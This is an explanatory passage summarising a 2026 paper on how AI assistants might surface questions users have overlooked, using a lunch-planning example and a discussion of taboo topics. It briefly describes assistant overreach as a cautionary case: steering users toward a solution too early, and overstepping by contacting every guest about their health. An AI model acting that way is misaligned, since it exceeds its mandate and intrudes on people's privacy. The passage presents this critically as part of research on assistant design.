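In *Knowing Isn't Understanding*, Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) argue that assistants should raise questions that users have overlooked, and that current ones treat ignorance only as uncertainty about things they already represent. But they warn that raising such questions without limits leads to overreach, in which an assistant overwhelms people with speculative possibilities or commits them to a direction too early.

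On this view, a speculative question should raise a subject for the user to explore and let her decide whether it matters. An example is "I've only considered cuisine and price. What else could make this lunch go wrong?" In contrast, "Since strong smells can be a problem, shall I order sandwiches?" assumes the concern and proposes a solution, and a busy manager may just agree. The experiments with suggested answers give some reason to expect this, since people readily adopted problems they would seldom have named themselves.

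Kaur and colleagues borrow a further limit from research on employees who take initiative. That research describes a core of fixed duties with little room to improvise, a surrounding zone where people can experiment because mistakes are easy to correct, and an outer boundary beyond which initiative becomes interference. A lunch assistant could reasonably ask an extra question or suggest a mild dish for approval. Writing to every guest about their health would cross the boundary, even if it uncovered the aversion.

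The paper also draws on a philosophical account of ignorance that includes taboo, meaning questions that social norms discourage people from asking. The colleague may dislike strong smells because she is pregnant and hasn't told the office. Asking the manager directly for the reason could force the manager to lie or reveal it, whereas a general question allows the reply "nothing strong-smelling, please." The paper argues for a position but doesn't test it, so users' responses to such questions have yet to be measured.
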